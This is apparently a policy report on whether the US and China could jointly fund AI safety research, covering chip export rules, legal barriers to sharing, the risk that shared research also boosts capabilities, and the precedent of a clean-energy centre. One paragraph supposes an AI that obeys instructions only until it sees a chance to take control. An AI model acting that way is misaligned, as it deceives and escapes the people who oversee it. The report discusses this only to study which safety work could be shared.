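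A government's enforced rules are better evidence of its priorities than its officials' speeches, and China's rules still deal mostly with content and users. So Chan's argument still fits Beijing's current actions, but it has become a weaker account of Beijing's fears.

China could also justify contributing without sharing the gravest American fears. Suppose that, in the worked example, the United States refused to pay the $6.44 billion bill alone and offered to split it equally. China would gain from accepting if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 0.017 percent, or 1 in 6,000, which is a sixth of the risk in the example.

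But the incidents don't all support joint funding. Most of them involved American models, and a Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should help pay to fix those. The security agency's warning was about adversaries, so the natural response is to spend more on China's own defences. American officials reason similarly. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, The Straits Times reported.

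### What the companies ask for

The nearest thing to a request for public money came from employees. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. "Support" could easily mean funding, and developing such tools is research. But the statement does not name China, a sum of money or anyone else who should pay.

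The tools they want don't exist yet. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control, where satellites could count missiles. Nobody can see from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering everyday questions. Developing a way to tell would be a good joint project, because without it neither government could rely on a limit on the speed of AI development.

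Amodei's September plan has three steps, none of which is a research fund. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they could check compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

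Amodei would combine cooperation with pressure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline, then turned to five principles for American legislation.

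Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These goals are compatible if a wide lead makes slowing down safe, as some of the race models suggest, though The New Indian Express objects that they conflict. The newspaper has a better point about China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but taking away its chips doesn't make it stop. If so, showing Chinese officials convincing evidence of danger might improve safety more than another export rule would. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has an interest in recommending them, although its advice could still be right.

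In May, OpenAI supported creating a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and weaknesses, and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. Governments would presumably have to pay for its staff, but it would be much closer to a standards agency than to a laboratory, and the article mentions no joint research budget.

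The companies may see little need for a joint laboratory, because they already have more computing power than it could buy. But without governments, they can't easily get an assurance that their competitors will slow down if they do.

### Chips for safety

China has wanted the United States to lift export controls since their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who hoped to get the controls lifted. The obvious trade is for Washington to sell China better chips in return for commitments on AI safety.

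Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider it. He regards the controls as "an act of aggression" and notes that China built powerful AI despite them.

His colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would hold narrow safety talks while tightening the controls to widen the American lead, giving the United States time to write good rules and then press China to adopt them. In May, Anthropic likewise urged Americans in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It argued that a closer race would leave companies on both sides less time for safety and make both governments afraid to regulate.

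Singer also rejects the trade and says the United States was right to reject it in 2024. He considers any broad détente in AI unrealistic and undesirable. He would start with talks on how to test models for extreme risks, with clear limits on what each side reveals. He says testing needs much more investment and research, but he doesn't suggest that the two governments pay for it together.

Mallaby's argument has a weakness. The more the chip controls slow China down, the more China might offer to have them lifted, but the more the United States would lose by lifting them. A trade is most likely when the Chinese government considers chips more important than the US government does.

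In the worked example, China's use of the safety research is worth $13.6 billion to the United States, while an equal Chinese payment is worth only $3.0 billion. If Americans again value their lead in AI at $3 trillion, a chip deal that raised the chance of losing it by a tenth of a percentage point would carry an expected loss of $3 billion. That would cancel the gain from China's money but not the gain from its use of the research. At half a percentage point, the expected loss would be $15 billion, more than either benefit. If the United States ever trades chips, it should therefore ask for changes in how Chinese companies handle dangerous models before it asks for cash.

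China's recent behaviour also suggests that the chips on sale are the wrong ones. The administration approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 in January, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He added that China was probably many years behind in chips. The offers that might tempt China are those the United States is least willing to make:

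| Possible concession | Position in late November 2026 | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| More H200 chips | On sale under licence, with few Chinese orders | No, once the chips arrive |
| More advanced Nvidia chips | Not on sale to China | No, once the chips arrive |
| Computing time in other countries | Suppliers need a US licence above a fixed limit | Yes, by ending access |

### The chip rule of November 2026

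The limit in the last row comes from a new rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power they can't buy. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury, Bessent's department, was therefore responsible for both the AI dialogue with China and this restriction.

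Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among them.

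BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that dealers will pass them on to China. Customers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

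China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

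John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes. A president who reversed it soon afterwards to get a research agreement would face critics in both parties.

The rule gave Washington one more thing to bargain with, because it could now offer to restore access that Chinese companies had until 19 November. China is unlikely to concede much in return, since it thinks the United States should not have taken the access away. Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

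The rule would also affect a joint laboratory on neutral ground. In Singapore, for example, the laboratory would need an American licence to receive its chips unless it qualified for the exemption. The smaller laboratory, with 2,000 superchips, would have at least six times the new computing-power threshold, so it would probably need permission if Chinese companies used most of that power. But BIS will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could approve a joint project without abandoning the rule.

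The November summit was also a small test of whether tougher controls end cooperation. Triolo, the consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had warned in May that Anthropic's approach would make technical safety talks harder, because the company publicly attributed Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. Three days after the new rule, Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. That favours McGuire only slightly, because leaders can make general promises in the middle of a quarrel, while scientists who need visas, data and computing time depend much more on goodwill.

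### What could move each treasury

A shock that hurt both countries would be the strongest motive for joint funding. Bessent is already worried about banks, and Chinese officials about critical infrastructure, so an AI attack that disrupted payments in both countries would concern the people who control the money. But governments would probably spend on repairs and their own defences first. Even the Hugging Face attack soon prompted private spending, when Nvidia formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and other companies to develop AI safety and security tools. And if a Chinese model attacked American banks, or an American model attacked Chinese banks, the victim might mistake it for an act of war, as Xiao fears. To motivate joint funding, the shock would therefore have to come from something neither government could blame on the other.

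The prospect of prestige might help win Trump's support. Sun thinks the president's wish to look like a peacemaker creates an opening on military AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman made a similar appeal, answering Trump's refusal to slow down by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. An equal share in a visible scientific project would support China's claim to be a responsible great power and answer the complaint that Americans want to shut it out of making the rules. But leaders can get most of this prestige from a signing ceremony, so it gives them more reason to announce a fund than to keep paying into it for five years.

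A joint programme would last longer if each government spent its share on its own universities, engineers and data centres, because legislators and officials would have something to show for the money even if the other side's research disappointed them. The United States would not have to send cash to China, and China could use its share to support its own chip industry. Free riding would also be less tempting, since each country would benefit from its own spending. The drawback is that each side might fund what its own industry wanted and call it safety, so they would need to agree on the topics first.

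A linked concession could be much smaller than the chips-for-safety trade. Washington might license computing time for the joint project alone, in a data centre under American control. Chinese scientists would use advanced hardware for safety research, and China would contribute money or staff in return. Because the United States would keep the chips, it could end the arrangement if China stopped contributing or used the time for something else. China might consider this a poor substitute for chips of its own. Congress might not allow even this limited access. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud computing.

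## Which safety work could be shared, and what the law allows

Even with licensed computing time, scientists on a joint project could do little until their governments agreed on what the scientists could show each other. American officials would want to know whether a safety method might also help China build more powerful AI. Laws in both countries also restrict what researchers may share with foreigners, sometimes including what they say in conversation.

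### How a safety method can make a model more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots to do what people ask, is a good example of capability leakage. Developers have a model write several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score r1 and r2, the reward model's estimate of the chance that people will prefer the first is

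P = 1 / (1 + e^(r2 − r1))

An answer that scores two points higher than another should therefore win about 88 percent of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, published by OpenAI in 2022, reported that the trained models made up facts less often than GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. People also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A rival that learned the method to make its models safer would also have learned how to get better answers from a much smaller model.

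Chinese developers now use RLHF too, so explaining it to them would reveal nothing new. How much sharing a method reveals depends on the method and on what the rival already knows.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the most important safety research could largely avoid this problem. In July 2025 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that governments would not help each other with cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use these against one another. But he said no government wants AI to take control away from people, so each would be glad to help the others prevent it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. He argued that the techniques for making an AI not want control are probably separate from those for making it clever, just as teaching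 a child to be good differs from teaching them to be clever. Each country could test ideas on its own best models, keep the models secret and share only the techniques that worked.

But the two kinds of technique often overlap. A company won't let an AI agent manage its accounts if the agent sometimes ignores instructions, and an army won't let such an agent near its weapons. Shared research that makes agents dependable therefore also helps a rival's companies and armed forces use them. Interpretability research might show a developer which parts of a model are useful, and so how to build a cheaper one. And a technique that works on a secret model may depend on how its developer trained it, in which case explaining the technique would mean revealing the training.

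Hinton could reply that an AI that obeys instructions may still want control, since it might obey only until it saw a chance to stop. He could add that a test for catching such a model would do little to make it more capable, which seems right. But nobody has a proven way to train the desire for control out of a very capable model, so it is too early to say how much sharing such a method would also reveal about making models more capable. It is safer to judge each kind of research separately.

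### Four kinds of research, four risks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint research. The first two are forms of capability leakage. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, or it might help the rival in particular. The third risk is exposing other secrets. Two countries that studied how AI might attack power grids, for example, would learn about each other's grids. The fourth is that joint work gives somebody a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

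They then rated four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
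| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score lowest because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The difficulty is political, because governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own industries.

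Verification research develops ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. It leaks little information because checking a claim reveals less than investigating from scratch. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, the checker only has to confirm or refute that. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might learn how its owner secures it, and a country that helped write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the software in public and paying people to find flaws would reduce the danger of such tampering.

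Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability has to draw out the model's best performance, and the methods for doing that can also make models more capable. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A precise test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would also let anyone trying to build such a model measure their progress, and writing the test takes expert knowledge that governments prefer to keep secret.

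Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. It has the highest risk ratings because people can use it for almost anything. Chips bought for safety experiments, for example, could also train a model for cyberattacks. But each side would be more likely to notice what the other was doing on shared machines, and some infrastructure is quite harmless. Two software packages for running tests, the British AI Security Institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveal no national secrets.

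These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and a Chinese panel might have worried more about backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues say only that protocols and verification look easier to cooperate on, not that rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure. They also leave the benefits of cooperating in each area to later work.

The easiest work to share in this ranking is also the cheapest, which is awkward for a joint budget. Writing protocols takes experts and meetings, and much verification research needs engineers and a modest number of chips. The largest cost of the $5 billion laboratory is its computers, which belong to the area with the highest ratings. The study doesn't rate research on training methods or interpretability, which would be a large part of that laboratory's work, so its ratings can't be used to determine whether Hinton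 is right.

American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Do the two countries worry about the same things?

Work that is safe to share is of little use unless both countries want it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and picked out 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. They labelled each passage by the risk or form of governance it discussed, then rated the two countries' overlap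 on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

The study found strong overlap between the two countries on two of eight types of risk: unreliable systems and users knowing too little about the systems they use. Overlap was weak only on privacy. It was moderate on the other five, which included dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. The countries agreed less about what to do. Of 13 forms of governance, only two showed strong overlap: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and officials together. Five showed weak overlap, including liability, risk assessments and limits on inputs such as compute.

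The label "moderate" can hide a lot of disagreement. American documents discussed chemical and biological weapons in terms of how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. A Chinese state think tank's benchmark tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee listed AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then dropped them from a later draft. This fits Chan's view that Beijing sees AI risk largely as a content problem.

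The American half of the comparison is badly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers also collected their documents in April 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. They didn't formally measure how consistently readers would label the same passage, though two of them rated each case of overlap separately and discussed their disagreements. Their results are better evidence of which subjects officials could discuss without quarreling than of what either government would now pay for.

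Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and ways of keeping advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. Bucknall and colleagues rate this work among the riskiest to share. The two views are compatible if officials agree on which dangers to test for and what result should stop a release, while each country writes its own test questions. For ordinary product safety, where less is secret, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that technical standards bodies develop common tests of reliability and resistance to attack.

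### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, worked on the same document study. His paper *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) compares what happened when the United States considered giving nuclear safety technology to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China and Russia in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an unauthorised explosion, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions of the locks were simple enough for Americans to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

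By the 1990s the locks were much more complicated and engineers had built them deep into the warhead, so it was hard to explain the locks without explaining the warhead. The United States did not give this technology to China, or later to Pakistan. It did help Pakistan guard its weapons, but some Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. Cooperation went furthest with Russia, where weapons scientists from both countries spent years working together. They came to trust each other and could pass on practical knowledge that is hard to write down.

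Ding argues that goodwill between leaders is enough to share a simple technology, because a speech or a short paper can convey the idea. Sharing a complicated technology also requires long contact between the people who understand it, which leaders can't create quickly.

A published AI safety method that Chinese engineers can program for themselves is like the early locks, and they would not have to fear a hidden switch. A method that works only with detailed knowledge of one company's training process is more like the later locks. One reason to start with simple joint tests is that scientists who had spent years on them would be better placed to share difficult work.

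Software also differs from locks in ways that make sharing riskier. RLHF made language models more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Anyone who obtains a working program can copy it and give it to others, and the owner can't get it back. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, but most frontier models belong to companies, which might refuse to explain their methods even if Washington wanted them to. On the other hand, researchers can test a new safety method on a model whose weights anyone can download, while the nuclear laboratories had no harmless bomb to test locks on.

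### What to publish, protect and keep at home

The two governments could publish most of the research that doesn't depend on secret models, such as incident definitions, safety procedures, software for running tests, verification tools, and new training methods tried only on models with public weights. A short review before publication could catch methods that add much more to a model's capability than to its safety. Most of this work would probably pass if both governments used Sheehan's example of a 25 percent gain in safety for a 2 percent gain in capability as a rough guide.

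Some results are useful to both governments but dangerous to publish. If a test shows that a released model can break into a common banking program, both governments need to know, but criminals shouldn't learn how before somebody fixes the flaw. Designs for checking chips are also dangerous to publish, because they may reveal how the chips work. Joint experiments on companies' private models could also be possible if researchers never handled the weights. Written rules would limit what the researchers could take home, and each government could see the project's records.

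Each country should keep secret the weights of its best models, the details of their training, the questions in its tests for weapons knowledge, and any plans of its power grids or military networks. The two countries could still tell each other that a model had failed a biological test, and what they had done about it, without revealing the questions.

Work can move between these groups. A software flaw is safe to publish once everyone has installed the fix, and a private model may matter little after its developer has released a better one. But if someone publishes a method that should have been kept secret, nobody can withdraw it.

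### American limits on sharing knowledge

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen in California has made a "deemed export" to China. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. Much ordinary AI software needs no licence for most Chinese recipients, but technology for designing advanced chips does need one. The November rule on remote access to chips separately restricts computing power.

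The government can extend the controls quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Quiver's *Liccardo, Bipartisan Lawmakers Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* reports that four members of the House asked for the legal basis of the decision. According to a copy of their release at Capitol Releases, they also asked what standards and evidence the department had used, and how it might apply them in future. Lawyers for a joint laboratory would have the same questions.

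These controls largely exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. The exemption suits a grant fund that publishes everything, but not work that has to stay secret for a while. Researchers who agree to keep results within the project can lose the exemption, and may then need licences to discuss the work with their own colleagues.

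The Entity List is a further obstacle. American exporters need a licence to send most goods, software or unpublished technology to the organisations on it, and the government usually refuses. Zhipu, a large Chinese AI developer, signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and the Commerce Department added it to the list in January 2025. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose yearly conference has brought Western safety researchers to China. Two of the more natural Chinese partners for a safety project are therefore among the hardest for Americans to work with. One helpful precedent, noted by Siddiqui and colleagues, is that the Biden administration made exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese ones on technical standards.

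Congress can also forbid agencies to spend money on cooperation. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises the work. NASA can make an exception if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials directly responsible for human rights abuses. It made one in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study Moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission.

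The original Wolf Amendment also covered the White House science office, but the office still took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department held that Congress couldn't stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. That argument might protect an AI dialogue from a similar ban, but it would be much harder to describe a $5 billion laboratory as diplomacy. The Wolf Amendment doesn't cover the Commerce Department or the National Science Foundation, which would be more likely to run an AI project. Congress could extend it to them with a few lines in a spending bill.

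Newer laws focus on individual researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 keeps federal research money from scientists who belong to "malign" foreign talent programmes, which include schemes that reward participants for handing over research or hiding their foreign ties. The act generally allows international projects with open and reciprocal exchange, but a contract that required secrecy could conflict with it. In 2025 the House added a much broader measure, the SAFE Research Act, to its defence bill, but the final law left it out. The measure would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with certain Chinese institutions.

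The two governments have an agreement on scientific cooperation, but it offers little help with joint AI safety research. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and their successors usually renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024, and in December the Biden administration and China extended it for five years from the date it expired. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the United States defines to include AI. It also adds rules on researchers' safety and on giving each side equal access to data. A joint project on frontier AI would need a separate agreement or an amendment to this one.

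### Chinese limits

Chinese scientists would also need permission to share some data. China's Data Security Law, in effect since 2021, requires a government security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad. The term covers data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Records of how an AI system failed in a bank or a power company could easily qualify. In 2024 China's internet regulator eased the rules by exempting data produced in international academic cooperation, as long as it contains no important data or personal information. Researchers could usually send test results on public models abroad freely, but not logs of real users' conversations.

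A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese organisations may export only with a licence or not at all. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. The rules cover technical cooperation as well as sales, and exporters need preliminary approval before starting substantive negotiations over a restricted technology. A Chinese company could therefore need permission before discussing the details of a method with American partners, much as an American company might under the deemed-export rule.

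Another Chinese rule, from 2021, requires companies to tell the government about security flaws in their own software and network equipment within two days. It also bars anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Joint testing of AI systems for hacking ability would uncover such flaws. Chinese researchers could report a flaw in an American program to the company that made it, but not to their American colleagues in a joint laboratory. American officials would also have to assume that the Chinese government might use a flaw before anyone repaired it.

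China's espionage law may discourage sharing even where no licence is needed. Since 2023 it has covered any documents or data related to national security and interests, and this wording is so broad that careful scientists could share less than the law allows.

### The Liccardo-Kiley bill

In September 2026 two House members from California, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, proposed a bill to remove some of the American obstacles. A press release on Targeted News Service said they would introduce it on the 22nd, three days before the White House announced the new dialogue with China.

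According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, the bill would lift legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. The deemed-export rule is the most likely such barrier. The bill would also direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards with China on model testing, independent audits, incident reports and compliance checks. The talks would focus on loss of control, alignment failures, weapons of mass destruction and major cyber risks. The two governments would also set up a hotline.

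The bill would bar the experts from sharing companies' intellectual property, anything that would help China distil American models, or sensitive information on cybersecurity and national security. It therefore allows technical discussion but protects much the same material that each country should keep private. Its usefulness would depend on how officials interpret "sensitive", because a broad reading would rule out most discussion of biological and cyber tests, two of the subjects the bill directs them to negotiate about.

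The bill would authorise $100 million for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common tests and standards. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending law. All of it would go to the American agency, and the bill includes no Chinese contribution. This would support the loosest of the possible designs for a joint project, two national programmes whose staff talk to each other. The sum is a tenth of what the smaller joint laboratory would cost.

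This funding is also not extra money for working with China, since other members of Congress want to fund the same centre for domestic reasons. FedScoop reports that a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The American Leadership in AI Act would provide only $10 million, according to the advocacy group ARI.

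Some proposed US laws would make cooperation harder. MeriTalk describes a bill that would keep China out of AI standards coalitions unless it met certain trade conditions, and would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using the resources of the US standards agency. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, to "decouple" American AI capabilities from China's. It would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations, so a joint laboratory could hardly operate under it.

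The Liccardo-Kiley bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and no committee vote on it was known by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that 11 other AI bills had passed a House committee but none had reached the floor. The new Democratic majority in the House may be more receptive to the Liccardo-Kiley bill, but someone would have to reintroduce it.

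### Who could remove the obstacles

A president who wanted a joint project could remove many of the American obstacles without Congress:

| American obstacle | What the executive can do alone | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on knowledge | Grant licences, or exempt the project by regulation | Nothing under current law |
| Entity List | Remove an organisation, or license its part in the project | Nothing under current law |
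| Narrow science agreement | Negotiate an amendment or a new agreement | Nothing, if it commits no new money |
| Wolf Amendment | Certify individual NASA activities as safe | Lifting the ban itself |
| Ban on malign talent programmes | Explain which projects remain acceptable | Changing the ban |
| Money for a joint laboratory | Use small sums from existing budgets | A multi-year budget in the billions |

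The president could let experts talk without the Liccardo-Kiley bill, because the Commerce Department could write an exemption for safety research like the earlier one for technical standards. But the bill would give scientists and companies more confidence that a conversation legal this year would still be legal next year. It would also give Congress monthly reports on the negotiations, which might make its members more willing to pay for something larger.

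In China, ministries can license a technology or clear data for export. Communist Party leaders can have a law changed if they want the project enough, and are unlikely to meet open opposition in the legislature. But local officials and universities may still hesitate until they have clear instructions, because they could be punished for revealing too much and would gain little from sharing more.

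The executive branch can grant or withdraw permission quickly. The Commerce Department can revoke a licence or put a partner on the Entity List without a vote in Congress. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year laboratory that opened in 2027 under licences from his administration would depend on his successor for about its last three years.

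## What earlier joint projects between rivals show

The United States and China have run a joint research programme that outlived the administration that started it. Both also help pay for ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, and the United States has kept operating a space station with Russia through their worst relations since the Cold War. None of these projects was about AI, but each required governments that distrusted one another to agree on who would pay and what to keep secret.

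### The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

Barack Obama and Hu Jintao, then China's president, announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) in Beijing in November 2009. The center had no building of its own, so its researchers worked at universities, companies and government laboratories in both countries. They studied cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

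The presidents promised at least $150 million of public and private money over five years, split evenly between the countries, according to their announcement in the US government archive govinfo. The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014* gives the same total and adds that half would come from companies and other partners. That left each government to provide $37.5 million, or $7.5 million a year. EE World reported that the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, had made $37.5 million available.

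*U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the Energy Department had committed $47.5 million by the end of fiscal year 2015, including the first money for a second five-year phase. Private partners roughly doubled the American side's spending. The audit covered only American money, so the evidence that China paid an equal share comes from the two governments themselves.

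The founding agreement of the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC), a protocol between the U.S. Department of Energy and two Chinese government bodies, had each government pay only its own researchers, unless both agreed otherwise for a particular project. Payment also depended on each government's budget. American officials never had to defend sending money to Beijing.

Each side had its own reasons to join. American companies wanted to show their products in China's enormous construction market, and companies paid in full for five demonstration buildings there. American scientists could use experimental facilities that the United States didn't have, and Chinese scientists could work with leading American laboratories. Both governments also wanted to be seen acting on climate change, since their countries together produced about 40 percent of the world's greenhouse gases.

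Intellectual property worried the Americans most, so the two sides settled it first. Each field of research needed a "Technology Management Plan", and no project could start until its participants agreed on one. An invention belonged to the side whose researchers made it, or to both sides if they made it together. Each country could use the project's inventions on its own territory. Either side could ask the other to delay publication for up to six months while it protected its rights. If talks failed, the two sides could agree to arbitration, but they never needed to.

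One American participant told the auditors that it had settled a licensing dispute with a Chinese company by pointing to the plan. The company wanted exclusive rights to the American technology in China, while the participant wanted to license it to others too. The participant got the terms it wanted.

The rules worked partly because companies kept their most valuable knowledge out of the programme. American participants shared know-how from outside the programme with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Some companies told GAO they would hesitate to share such know-how with any possible competitor, and others didn't trust Chinese courts to protect it. Two vehicle companies said they would never share it in joint research.

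Even so, the researchers exchanged useful data. Battery tests can take years because engineers have to drain each battery again and again, and American and Chinese vehicle teams saved months of work by pooling their results. Coal researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model an American one and found that capturing its carbon dioxide could cost much less than they had thought. These exchanges look a lot like the sharing of test results that Sheehan and Castro recommend for AI.

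It is harder to say whether CERC was worth the money. By the end of 2015 it had supported about 1,100 researchers and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, including energy-saving software for buildings. The Energy Department had set no targets for these measures, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the results were good or poor. The department told GAO in February 2020, during the final year of the second phase, that it now had targets.

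American officials also said the trust built by working together helped Obama and Xi make a joint climate announcement in November 2014, and so helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. They may be right, but they ran the programmes, and Obama and Xi had other reasons to want a climate deal.

At the same 2014 meeting, the two presidents extended CERC from 2016 to 2020 and added research on energy and water, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*. The programme continued through Trump's first term, though with less activity. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown professor, has compiled a database of more than 400 clean energy agreements between China and other countries. She says in Georgetown University's *Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China* (2023) that Washington signed a record number of climate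 and energy agreements with China under Obama and no new ones under Trump. At the Wilson Center's *Book Talk*, she explained that without a signal from the top, work stalls at lower levels even when it isn't politically sensitive.

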